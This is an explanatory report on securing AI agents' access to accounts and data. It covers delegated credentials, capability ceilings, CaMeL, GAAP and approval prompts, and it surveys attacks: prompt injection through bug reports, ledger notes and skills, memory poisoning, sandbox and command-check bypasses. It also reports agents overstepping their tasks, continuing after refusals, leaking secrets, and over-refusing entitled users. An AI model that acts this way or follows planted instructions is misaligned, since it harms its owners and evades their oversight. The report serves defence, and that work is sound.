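Members of the group described private equity firms whose assistants read confidential takeover documents while logged in as partners, and insurers whose agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. In each case, the log recorded the agent's work as a person's. This complicates investigations and also weakens software that detects stolen accounts by comparing activity with each person's normal behavior. When an agent makes thousands of calls an hour under an employee's name, a thief's activity on that account is harder to notice.

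The group's main recommendation is that every agent have its own identity, linked to the person or organisation it works for. It wants most tokens to expire within minutes. Its members had seen companies store agents' tokens that lasted four months. The group also wants services to stop relying on API keys, but agent owners can't always avoid them. When the group wrote in March 2026, most model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an API key for direct access.

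The argument about logs follows from how shared credentials work, and doesn't depend on who makes it. Ranking the practice above every other threat is a judgement based on members' observations rather than a count of incidents, and the foundation develops the kind of standards it recommends. A separate identity would not have stopped Invariant's attack on GitHub if the agent's own token had covered the same private repositories. The group replies to objections like this that resistance to prompt injection isn't enough either, because even an agent that ignored every planted instruction could do harm if it had too many privileges or used credentials that nobody could audit.

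### What a private person can do

Most of these methods assume a company that manages its employees' accounts. Ana has a mail account with one firm, a calendar with another and a code account with a third, and no identity provider decides what her agent may do across all of them.

In *Fixing Auth for Personal AI Agents*, Haldar describes the two options private users have. They can give an agent either an OAuth token, which limits it to the functions a service offers to other programs, or their password. A token's scopes can be too coarse, as they are for mail, but they can also be too narrow. For example, a token might not let Ana's agent change a delivery address in a web shop.

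Some sites offer no API, so an agent can use them only through their web pages, usually in a browser where the user has logged in. South says that services can then hardly distinguish the agent from the user, and that the agent bypasses controls designed for APIs. Web Bot Auth, an IETF proposal, would let an agent's platform sign its web requests to prove where they come from. A shop could then recognise the platform, but the signature would not show what the user had allowed the agent to buy.

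Ana could also create an account for the agent and share selected things with it, such as one calendar or a single code repository.

| | Ana's password or session | Separate account for the agent | Delegated access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Nearly everything Ana can | What she shares with the account | What the token's scope permits |
| Who appears in the log | Ana | The agent's account | Ana and the agent, if the service records the actor |
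| How Ana ends it | Changes the password and closes open sessions | Stops sharing | Withdraws the permission |
| Where it works | Most websites | Services with suitable sharing | Services with a suitable API |

Haldar rejects service accounts for personal agents. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, but a personal agent works on one person's data, and he thinks its actions should remain tied to that person. He wants large identity providers such as Google and Microsoft to name the agent in the token. A service could then block all agents from deleting an account or resetting a password, even if their owners may do both.

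His objection is weaker where sharing works well. Ana can already limit her agent by inviting it to a single repository, without a new standard, and her colleagues can see in the log which changes it made. For mail, delegated access is better than a separate account, because the agent would otherwise write from an address that Marta doesn't know. Permission should preferably be limited to reading and drafting. Handing over a password makes sense only for a site where Ana could tolerate anything the agent might do, and only if she uses that password nowhere else.

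### One agent for two people

Ana and Marta now start a project together and share an agent in a group chat. Ana may read the list of fees they pay to freelancers, but Marta may not. The harness holds a separate delegated token for each woman and attaches the right one to every request. This seems safe, but it can fail:

1. Ana asks what the project will cost. The harness fetches the fee list with her token.
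2. The list stays in the agent's context, or in a cache, which is a store of recent results that saves fetching them again.
3. Marta asks what the designer charges.
4. The model finds the answer in its context and replies.

The service that holds the list receives no request in the last two steps, so it cannot refuse Marta. Delegation controls who may fetch information, but not who sees it afterwards.

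In this example, if the agent gave Ana details of the fees in the group chat, it had already leaked them. South describes the same problem with a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a company channel. The agent can read salaries, but most people in the channel may not. Its posts there should use only information that everyone in the channel has permission to see. OAuth handles one user's authority at a time, and in October 2025 South knew of no popular protocol for shared agents.

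Under the July revision of MCP, an agent's program may also cache a server's list of tools for as long as the server permits. If the list depends on the user, a shared cache could show Marta tools that only Ana should know about. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Spec* (Gustavo, 2026) includes cache sharing between users among the revision's changes that affect security.

As one remedy, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) proposes keeping a separate context, memory and cache for each person, so that nothing from one user's sessions can affect another's. This would stop Marta's private questions from drawing on Ana's fee list. But the agent could no longer use what it learned from one woman to help the other, which would remove some of the benefit of sharing it.

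Another approach leaves the information in one context and relies on the model not to reveal it to the wrong person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that developers train most models on conversations with a single user, so the models don't reliably track who is allowed to know what. *Harness-MU* (2026) tries to help by having the system supply each user's authorisation as a fact that the model must not change, but the model still has to write replies that respect it.

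Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models with simulated users. In one task, a model guarded information such as a salary database. Some users had permission to see it, and others tried to get it without permission, for example by falsely claiming authorisation. They scored each model on keeping the information secret from users without permission and on helping those who had it.

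| Model | Privacy score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.2 kept every secret, partly by refusing people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 did fairly well at both protecting secrets and answering entitled people, though it still leaked at times. Several models did worse as conversations got longer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a short test before deployment could give Ana and Marta too much confidence.

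Models also disclose too much when they serve one user and nobody is attacking them. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin et al., 2026) tested nine models as office assistants that had to find information and send it to someone else. The 125 scenarios included messages to superiors, subordinates, colleagues and outsiders. Each scenario normally contained four items the recipient needed and four the sender should withhold. For example, an agent might need to send a negotiating partner an offer without revealing the price at which its own side would walk away.

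The models disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. The worst model, named Grok-3 in the paper's results and Grok-4 in its list of models, disclosed 26.7% of all sensitive items. DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations, but it passed on only 53.1% of the necessary information. The data was synthetic, and another model judged the answers, agreeing with human reviewers 83% to 91% of the time. Newer models may do better.

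A general instruction to withhold sensitive information reduced GPT-5's violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also reduced the share of necessary information the agent passed on from 93.0% to 81.0%. The violation rate nearly doubled when users listed sources for the agent to consult without first removing sensitive ones, as a busy person might.

It is safer for the harness to keep the fee list out of the context Ana and Marta share. Ana can then ask about fees in a private session, with her own token, and decide herself what to tell Marta.

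## Authorising each action against the task

The agent-centric model's central claim is that a valid credential does not show that an action belongs to the task. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to move one call and it deletes her dentist's appointment instead. The calendar token she delegated to it permits both operations.

OpenAI's guide for companies, from August 2026, illustrates the problem with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep processing invoices. The vendor may be approved and the price may be below the payment limit, so every check could succeed. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because a renewal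 fits none of its rules. An agent may infer that the renewal helps with its task and pay for it.

This failure can happen without an attacker or a stolen secret. Preventing it requires a check outside the model that compares each action with a description of the task.

### The capability ceiling

Silverlock's Agent Access Model, which Cloudflare published in August 2026, is a design for such a check. It starts from a capability ceiling, which is fixed before each task and limits what the agent may do during it.

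1. Someone writes a template for a kind of task, listing the actions it needs.
2. When a task starts, an access engine compares the template with what the user may do, what the agent service may do, and what the owner of each resource permits. The ceiling contains only the actions that all four allow.
3. A broker issues a credential that names the agent, the user and the task, and that expires no later than the task ends.
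4. For each action, the harness writes out the complete request, including the resource, the recipient and any other detail that affects its reach, and freezes it.
5. The engine checks the frozen request against the ceiling. If the request passes, the harness sends it unchanged.

Freezing the request prevents another program from changing the recipient between the check and the sending, a change that DPoP would not detect.

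If *T* is the set of actions in the template, *U* what the user may do, *A* what the agent service may do and *R* what the resource owners permit, the ceiling *C* is:

*C* = *T* ∩ *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *R*

Suppose Ana asks her agent to fix a bug in a shared repository, and consider six possible actions:

| Action | Template (*T*) | Ana (*U*) | Agent service (*A*) | Resource owner (*R*) | In the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
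| Read the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Propose a change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merge the change | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a release | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Run paid tests | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send mail | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent may read the code and propose a change. It can't merge the change because the repository's owner accepts merges only from people, and it can't run the paid tests because only Marta may spend the project's money. Ana's mail token would work, but this task doesn't include sending mail. If a planted bug report contained an instruction to mail the code to a stranger, the engine would block the email, even though Ana, her agent and her mail service all normally permit sending.

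The agent cannot raise the ceiling during a task, and renewing a credential does not raise it either. Wider access requires a new task. Silverlock would use records of past runs to improve the templates for later ones. It might propose removing a permission that many successful runs never used, or adding one that legitimate work was repeatedly blocked for lacking. A person decides whether to accept each change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine, and a rarely used permission may be needed to recover from a fault.

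Templates suit a company that runs the same job every night, because it can reuse one template for every run. Ana's requests vary more. In one day she may ask her agent to move a call, compare two phone contracts and find an old photograph. She is unlikely to write a template for each, so she would depend on templates supplied by her agent's vendor or drafted by a model from her requests.

### Closing channels after a protected read

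A task may need both private data and a way to send something out, so its ceiling has to include both. Silverlock therefore adds the Trust Ratchet, which removes some of the agent's capabilities for the rest of the task when the agent requests protected data.

His example is an agent that reconciles a finance team's accounts each night. For ten minutes, its ceiling allows it to fetch a settlement report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor, and post a summary to the finance team's chat channel.

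1. The agent fetches the report. The policy classes it as protected, so the harness holds it back from the model.
2. The system withdraws access to the processor and its support desk, leaving only the two ledgers and the summary.
3. The harness stops any outstanding work that relied on the old permissions, and the network closes the affected connections. Each component confirms the change. If one fails to confirm, the report stays blocked.
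4. The harness gives the report to the model, and the agent reads the ledgers.
5. A note in one ledger contains planted text telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the harness refuses. If the agent attempts a direct connection to the same destination, the network refuses that too.

The original ceiling would have permitted the support case. The system refuses it only because the agent has since read protected data.

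An attacker could also try to leak data through the summary, so Silverlock limits what the summary can contain. A trusted program checks the result against a fixed form and stores it. The form has fields for a status and totals but no free text. The model receives an identifier that it can use only to post the stored result to the finance channel. Data could still leak if an attacker had taken over the channel or if the form had too many fields.

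Ana's agent could work similarly when it reschedules a call. After it read her mail, its only permitted output would be a message to Marta containing a date and a time. Someone would have to decide in advance which data is protected. Under Silverlock, a task with unclassified inputs, which can include notes from the agent's memory, should start in the restricted state or not at all.

Cloudflare's WriteGuard, which was still in closed beta, implements part of the design. It lets an agent change data only with tools that an administrator has listed, and records which agent and session made each change. Cloudflare says it uses WriteGuard on its own MCP servers but gives no figures on how well it works.

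### Google's Beyond Zero

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's successor to BeyondCorp. The successor also decides on each action separately, but an AI system, which the paper calls a reasoning engine, makes part of the decision.

Fixed rules set a baseline for every action. The engine also checks who is asking, what that person should be working on, how sensitive the data is, and what the person or agent has done recently. It may allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge, which might require the user to explain the request, touch a security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval.

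Valente and Zalewski expect the system to handle thousands of decisions a second, and AI analysis would be too slow for many of them. Google's design therefore has AI prepare much of the information in advance. The AI extracts work assignments from personnel and project records and labels documents by sensitivity, so that a quick check can use the results. Slower analysis continues in the background and can cut off someone's access later.

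In the paper's main example, an agent called SalesGenie has permission to read sales reports but tries to query a confidential strategy document in Google Drive. BeyondCorp would allow this because the agent, the user and the device all have valid credentials. Beyond Zero finds that the user works only on financial-services accounts in one region and has recently tried to open other unrelated material. The document is in the highest confidentiality class, and a policy requires a suitable work assignment for access to that class. The user must therefore confirm that the request was intentional and get approval from the team that owns the document. The user does neither, and after a longer analysis the system restricts the user's access, normally without a human decision.

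The rule that stops SalesGenie is fixed. The AI supplies the facts the rule needs, such as the user's assignment and the document's sensitivity. An error in those facts could still lead to a wrong decision, but an auditor could at least read the rule.

### Limiting actions or judging them

Silverlock wants to give an agent fewer capabilities so that there is less to judge, while Valente and Zalewski want to judge each action better. The designs are compatible, as Silverlock says, but they differ in how far they make security depend on a model's judgement.

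The case for limits is that an owner can inspect and test them before a task begins, and that they always produce the same decision. Text planted by an attacker can't add an exception to a fixed list, but a model that judges intent may have to rely on such text. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, praises a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept the drawback of this approach, which is that their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* reports similar doubts about Google's plan. A Hacker News commenter called access controls whose decisions can vary a "terrible idea", and some practitioners said such decisions are harder to predict, test and audit.

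The case for judgement is that a fixed rule can treat two actions as the same when they mean different things. If the ceiling for OpenAI's invoice agent allowed payments up to a certain amount to approved vendors, the subscription renewal would pass. The template would exclude it only if its writer had thought to require an approved invoice for every payment. A model that read the details might notice the new commitment without a specific rule. Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. Silverlock concedes that people who write policies may grant too much to avoid support requests.

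There is no published outcome data for either design that could settle the matter. Adkins and Ramamoorthy wrote in *Going Beyond Zero* (July 2026) that Google's early internal deployments were improving detection of access abuse, but they gave no numbers. Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva quoted by InfoQ, called the original paper aspirational and pointed out that Google had not yet built all the components.

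More figures exist for a narrower system, Claude Code's auto mode, in which the judge is a model called a classifier. In the study where 13.6% of developers refused a dangerous command, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, according to Hyrax, a software vendor that reported Anthropic's results. An earlier Anthropic benchmark, which Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites, found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of actions in which the agent had been overeager. An outside test of deliberately ambiguous cases found a far higher miss rate, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

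Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is unclear or when it has too little information about the environment. Fixed rules are also most likely to need help in these situations. A classifier that misses one dangerous action in nine can be far better than an inattentive person and still not be reliable enough to protect Ana's savings. OpenAI's guide suggests a sensible division of labour, in which enforced limits prevent effects that must never happen automatically and a reviewing model flags ambiguous cases within those limits.

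### CaMeL

An agent can fix its steps for each task before it reads anything untrusted, instead of relying on a template. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions introduced in 2025, works this way. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after what he called two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

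*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the original design, explains how that design divides the work between two models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Suppose Ana writes, "Send Marta the document she asked for in her last letter."

1. The planning model sees Ana's request but not the letter. It writes a short program that finds the letter, extracts the document's name, fetches the document and sends it to Marta.
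2. The interpreter runs this program and makes the tool calls.
3. To get the document's name, the interpreter passes the letter to a quarantined model, which can't call tools. The quarantined model returns the name.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against security policies.

Planted text in the letter can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the letter. But the text could make the quarantined model output the name of Ana's tax return instead of the document Marta wanted, and the plan would then send Marta the wrong file. If the tax return is labelled as readable only by Ana, the policy blocks the message.

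*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the plan is safe only if the quarantined model's answers do not control which steps the program takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapts CaMeL for several agents, discusses a flaw that Garby and colleagues found in the labelling. Suppose a plan changes a setting only if the letter contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the setting keeps its old value and its "trusted" label, even though the letter determined the outcome. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak information when it retries a plan after an error.

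### GAAP

CaMeL relies on a trustworthy user request and correct labels for untrusted data. GAAP, the system presented in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026), relies on neither. It treats the model, its provider and everything the model reads as possibly hostile, and controls which personal data may go to which party.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to check her in for a flight:

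1. GAAP keeps Ana's personal data in a database. The model sees names such as "date of birth" but not the values.
2. The model writes a plan that refers to the data by name.
3. GAAP runs the plan and tracks each piece of data through it. Before a call to an outside service, it works out which data the call would disclose and to whom.
4. If Ana has already decided whether the airline may have her date of birth, GAAP applies that decision. Otherwise it asks her and saves the answer, unless she permits the disclosure only once.
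5. It records the disclosure in a log.

The log can prevent a later leak. Ana might ask her agent to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend without remembering that it could contain her passport number. Because the log shows that the airline received the number, GAAP prompts Ana for permission to share it with the friend. To avoid needless prompts, GAAP uses descriptions of each service, which might state, for example, that the airline never sends back a password. Its guarantee depends on these descriptions being correct.

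Private information can also leak through an agent's choice of action. One attack in the GAAP tests tells the agent to call one tool if the user has diabetes and another if not. Neither call needs to contain the diagnosis, but someone who sees which call arrives can work it out. GAAP therefore treats both calls as disclosures of the diagnosis. If it blocks a call, it also marks the resulting error as private, so that an attacker cannot infer the diagnosis from the refusal.

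In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP on 20 tasks, including ordering food, scheduling a meeting and filling in a tax form. The agent ran on GPT-5 and had access to 48 tools. The researchers tried three attacks:

- adding the user's US Social Security number to every tool call;
- adding the user's phone number to every email;
- using the Social Security number wherever a task needed the phone number.

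GAAP blocked every attack. Without protection, the first attack succeeded in 75% of tasks, and the other two succeeded in every task where they applied. The researchers also tested a model that judged each tool call, and Conseca, a system in which an isolated model writes the policy. The judge let through 15% of the first attack, and Conseca blocked all of it. Neither stopped the number swap, although that attack applied to only two of the 20 tasks. A later revision of the paper lists seven attacks, and GAAP blocked all of them too.

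The April version also measured how many tasks each system completed when not under attack. It used the same 20 tasks and AgentDojo, a standard test covering office work, banking, chat and travel.

| System | Completed, 20 tasks | Completed, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| GAAP | 76.0% | 64.6% |
| CaMeL, one attempt at a plan | Not tested | 64.6% |
| CaMeL, up to ten attempts | Not tested | 71.0% |
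| Model as judge | 75.0% | 69.8% |
| Conseca | 72.0% | 45.3% |

GAAP therefore lost 5 percentage points on the researchers' own tasks and 15.5 on AgentDojo. In the later revision, which replaces Python plans with a simpler planning language, the loss is at most 10%. In the April tests, GAAP took 13% longer than the unprotected agent, but its model fees for all 20 tasks were lower, at $0.52 compared with $0.67.

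It also interrupted the user 39 times over those tasks, and would have done so 58 times without saved answers from earlier tasks. Ana would see fewer questions as her answers accumulated, but each new contact or service could prompt new ones.

GAAP protects only confidentiality. It would not stop a manipulated agent from deleting Ana's mail, and it doesn't protect private details she types into her request.

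### Later tests of CaMeL

CaMeL works best when a model can write the whole plan before it reads any outside material. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested it on summarising web pages, where the steps are the same whatever a page contains. The paper describes this as a favourable case. None of the 210 attacks leaked the secret they targeted, and 9 of 10 summaries of harmless pages were satisfactory.

In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced the success rate of newly generated attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. Another defence in the same test let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of tasks. An owner might reasonably prefer that defence for low-risk work and CaMeL for an agent with access to a bank account.

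*AgentDyn* (2026) used more open-ended tasks, in which an agent often has to follow helpful instructions that it finds while working. Nearly all the defences that had done well on older tests struggled. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the models, so the fact that no attacks succeeded is only weak evidence that it is secure.

*AutoDojo* classes only 18 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks as fully specified. In 12 others, even the choice of action was open. This partly explains CaMeL's difficulty, because its planner has to choose the steps in advance, but CaMeL also failed the 18 fully specified tasks. Another obstacle is that CaMeL needs policies written for each set of tools, so *AutoDojo* did not run its own test of CaMeL on AgentDyn.

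GAAP can handle some tasks that CaMeL can't. One of its test tasks was to read a file and carry out the instructions in it. GAAP asked the user for permission to show the file to the model, which then wrote a new plan. This means text in the file can determine what the agent does, though GAAP still controls where the private data may go.

### Actions that need a person's approval

An owner may want to review some actions before allowing them. OpenAI's guide proposes requiring approval for changing live systems, moving sensitive data, and taking significant financial or external actions. It also tells companies to identify outcomes that would be irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to notice. For Ana, such actions might include making a payment, deleting many messages, merging code and sending a file to someone new.

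Silverlock would involve a person when a company creates or changes a template, and when a task reaches a high-risk action that its ceiling already includes. Approval of a high-risk action covers a fixed resource, scope and period. It can't add an action to the ceiling or reopen a channel that the Trust Ratchet has closed. If Ana forgot to include something, she has to start a new task, but an agent under an attacker's influence can't talk her into giving it wider access halfway through.

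A refusal also needs a lasting effect. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the intended boundary. If Ana refuses to let her agent send a file, the harness should block other ways of sending that file during the task, not just the command she saw.

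### What the approval request should show

Many approval requests give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some overlap. The requests typically showed a command rather than its effect on the files. For example, a command to run a project's setup script looks routine but can execute any code in the script.

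OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, instead of only the name of a familiar service. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the user could undo the action. A request that read "Allow mail tool?" would be of little use to Ana. A better one would say that the agent wants to send the freelancers' fee list to an address she has never written to, and that she won't be able to recall the message.

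Even a clear description of one action may not be enough for Ana to judge it. Suppose the agent copies the fee list into a shared document and later asks to invite a new reader. The invitation looks harmless unless Ana also sees the earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links the current request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequence.

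### Approval fatigue

People read requests less carefully when they receive many of them. Hyrax reports that in a study with planted dangerous commands, developers stopped about 17% of those commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Other studies support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness because most of the commands are probably safe.

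In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 AI agent users said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through university departments and LinkedIn. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than trust in the agent. Silverlock compares the problem to User Account Control, a Windows feature that asked for confirmation so often that people stopped paying attention.

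People may pay more attention to a whole plan. Hyrax also cites Anthropic's figure that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. Some probably disliked the proposed method rather than seeing a danger, but they were evidently not approving everything by reflex. This supports asking Ana to approve a short description of the task's limits at the start, then asking again only about the few actions that could do serious harm.

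Systems with strict guarantees also depend on Ana's attention. GAAP can enforce her decision about who receives her passport number, but if she clicks "allow" without reading the question, it will enforce that decision too. Fewer questions would help, as would rules that apply without asking her. *Options, Not Clicks* presents Conleash, a tool that lets a user write a rule, such as never sending a tax form to other people, and enforces it while the agent works.

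## Where the agent-centric model fails

The agent-centric model makes five assumptions:

1. Every consequential action passes through a checkpoint that can refuse it.
2. The harness and the other programs that apply the rules work correctly.
3. The agent's stored state, meaning its memory, standing instructions and skills, is trustworthy.
4. Permissions can express what the owner wants.
5. Online services offer scopes as narrow as the task.

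Each of them has failed, in ordinary use or in a test.

### Actions that bypass the checkpoint

The harness checks a command but not the child processes that the command starts. Suppose Ana's current task permits running a project's tests but not sending mail. The harness approves the test command, but the test script then starts a second program, which reads her mail token from the disk and contacts the mail service directly. That request doesn't pass through the harness, so the harness can't check it against the task's limits.

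*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) demonstrated a similar bypass on a live OpenClaw installation. The researchers installed a skill that looked up information about an internet address. The skill's written instructions were harmless, but its script started a background process that deleted the agent's whole workspace while the lookup returned a normal answer. OpenClaw can run a skill's scripts without the model reading them first. In the study's 14 script attacks, the harmful action succeeded every time with two of the four models and 98.6% of the time with a third. The fourth, GPT-5.4, sometimes read the script and refused, which lowered its rate to 77.1%.

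Remote tool servers are also outside the harness's control. Ana's harness can check that the agent asked a scheduling server for a free hour on Friday, but the server uses her calendar token on another company's machine. The server also writes the tool descriptions that the model reads. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) points out that models may treat these descriptions as instructions, and cites attacks in which a server's operator later changed them. A harness can compare a new description with the one Ana approved, but it can't detect a change in what the server does.

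The agent-centric model also fails when the owner carries out the harmful step. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a skill called yahoofinance from ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills. Its instructions presented an extra program as required, and the agent passed this on to its owner. An owner who followed the advice installed malware by hand. OpenClaw's rules for commands did not apply, because the agent ran no command.

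The best way to handle child processes is to have the operating system confine every program that a command starts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents already do this, though the evidence comes mainly from the companies themselves. An owner can't confine a remote server, and can only limit the token and data they give it. Confinement also doesn't protect an owner who installs malware outside the sandbox.

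### Flaws in the harness

A sandbox protects the computer only if the program that sets it up does so correctly. OpenClaw can run tools inside an isolated Docker container, but early versions passed the container's settings to Docker without checking them. Someone who could influence those settings could give the sandboxed program control of Docker, and through it the rest of the computer. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, which suggests there had been little checking before.

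This was one of 470 security advisories (notices describing a flaw) that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted them by the part of the system that failed:

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for running commands | 77 | 16.4% |
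| Tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

Many of these flaws affected the checks that an agent-centric system depends on. For example, the harness has to recognise the sender of a message to decide for whom the agent is acting. OpenClaw let owners list permitted Telegram senders by username. Telegram users can give up their usernames, and a stranger who claimed a listed one would have become a permitted sender. Matching by username was intended behaviour in the project's tests. OpenClaw now requires Telegram's permanent numeric IDs and provides a tool to convert old lists. Developers had written the sender check separately for each messaging service, and Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 cases of the same basic mistake in the advisories up to February.

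OpenClaw's list of permitted commands had a different weakness. The checker read each command as text, while the shell, the program that runs commands, interprets it by more complicated rules. In three cases that the developers fixed in late February, the checker misidentified where part of a command ended, which program the command would start, or which options it would turn on. A command could therefore pass the check and still do something the owner had not allowed.

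OpenClaw also lets one agent session send a prompt to another. It used to store such a prompt as if the user had typed it, so an attacker who had manipulated one session could give orders in another. The developers now label these messages with their origin. Suwansathit and colleagues describe how an attacker could combine three other flaws, none rated critical, to get from a tool call that leaked the gateway's token to full control of the computer. One step worked because anyone who could request a command could also change the rules about which commands needed approval.

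The number of advisories depends on how hard people look for flaws. A coordinated audit produced the first 73, another 150 followed in the second half of February, and 247 more came in March and April as the project's reporting process improved. A rival product with fewer advisories may have had fewer researchers examining it. The total also doesn't show how many owners lost anything or how many flaws remain.

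*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) gives a different view, based on reports from users. The study started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 GitHub issues with a security label. Two language models selected 1,218 posts that might be relevant, and human reviewers kept 162 of these and 180 of the GitHub issues. They matched each report to MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and found 521 instances of 59 types.

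Access control accounted for 184 of the instances, or 35.3%. Exposure of sensitive information accounted for 96, injection (untrusted input that changes what a program does) for 87, and unsafe execution of code for 61. One report could count several times. One user posted that OpenClaw sent messages on Discord and Instagram without his permission after he had connected it to Discord and Telegram.

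These numbers cover only problems that people chose to report in public. They can't show how likely Ana is to have a problem, because the study has no count of people who used OpenClaw without trouble or had a problem they never noticed. Akhond and colleagues did not reproduce the flaws, and they caution that an entry means only that a report contained evidence of a weakness. Their two reviewers agreed exactly on 95.1% of the Reddit posts and 97.2% of the GitHub issues, which shows that the sorting was consistent but not that the original reports were accurate.

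Patches exist for the individual flaws described here. Suwansathit and colleagues propose a more general remedy, replacing the separate checks in each part of the program with a single enforcement point that checks each request together with its origin. They have not built or tested it. The origin labels between sessions are a small step in this direction. Reddit users gave 543 pieces of practical advice, most often to reduce the agent's access (27%) or to isolate it (17%). The percentages don't measure how well this advice works.

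### Poisoned memory and instructions

A harness that works perfectly can still load bad instructions. OpenClaw puts several stored files into the model's context at the start of each session, and the agent updates some of them as it learns about its owner. Wang and colleagues divide this stored state into three kinds:

| Kind of state | What it contains | How they poisoned it in one attack |
|---|---|---|
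| Capability | Skills, including their scripts | Added a useful skill with a harmful script |
| Identity | The agent's rules and character, and a profile of its owner | Recorded an attacker's address as the owner's backup location |
| Knowledge | Long-term memory of facts and habits | Recorded a false habit of refunding customers |

The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with live connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. Stripe was in test mode, and the researchers controlled every address that received mail. In six of the 12 scenarios they designed, the agent leaked private data, such as a passport scan, medical notes or API keys. In the other six, it did something hard to undo, such as cancelling subscriptions, permanently deleting mail or sending a notice that ended a contract.

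Most attacks had two stages:

1. The researchers told the agent to record something false, or installed a skill that contained the attack.
2. In a new session, they made a request that relied on it. After planting the false refund habit, for instance, they asked for "the usual refund pass".

The agent issued a batch of refunds without asking when it had the false memory, although it had treated the refunds as a significant step and asked for confirmation when the memory was absent.

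Each model faced 12 cases without poisoning and 76 with it, and the researchers averaged the results of five runs. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation. A refusal, a question or a request for missing information counted as a successful defence. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No poisoning | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
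|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 44.2 | 33.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7 | 83.3 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Average | 24.6 | 74.4 | 64.3 | 68.3 |

Opus 4.6 resisted best, but poisoning still more than tripled the rate at which attacks on it succeeded. A better model helped with harmful instructions in a skill's text. Opus followed them in 3.3% of cases, compared with 75.0% for Sonnet. But when the harm was in a script, both models failed every time.

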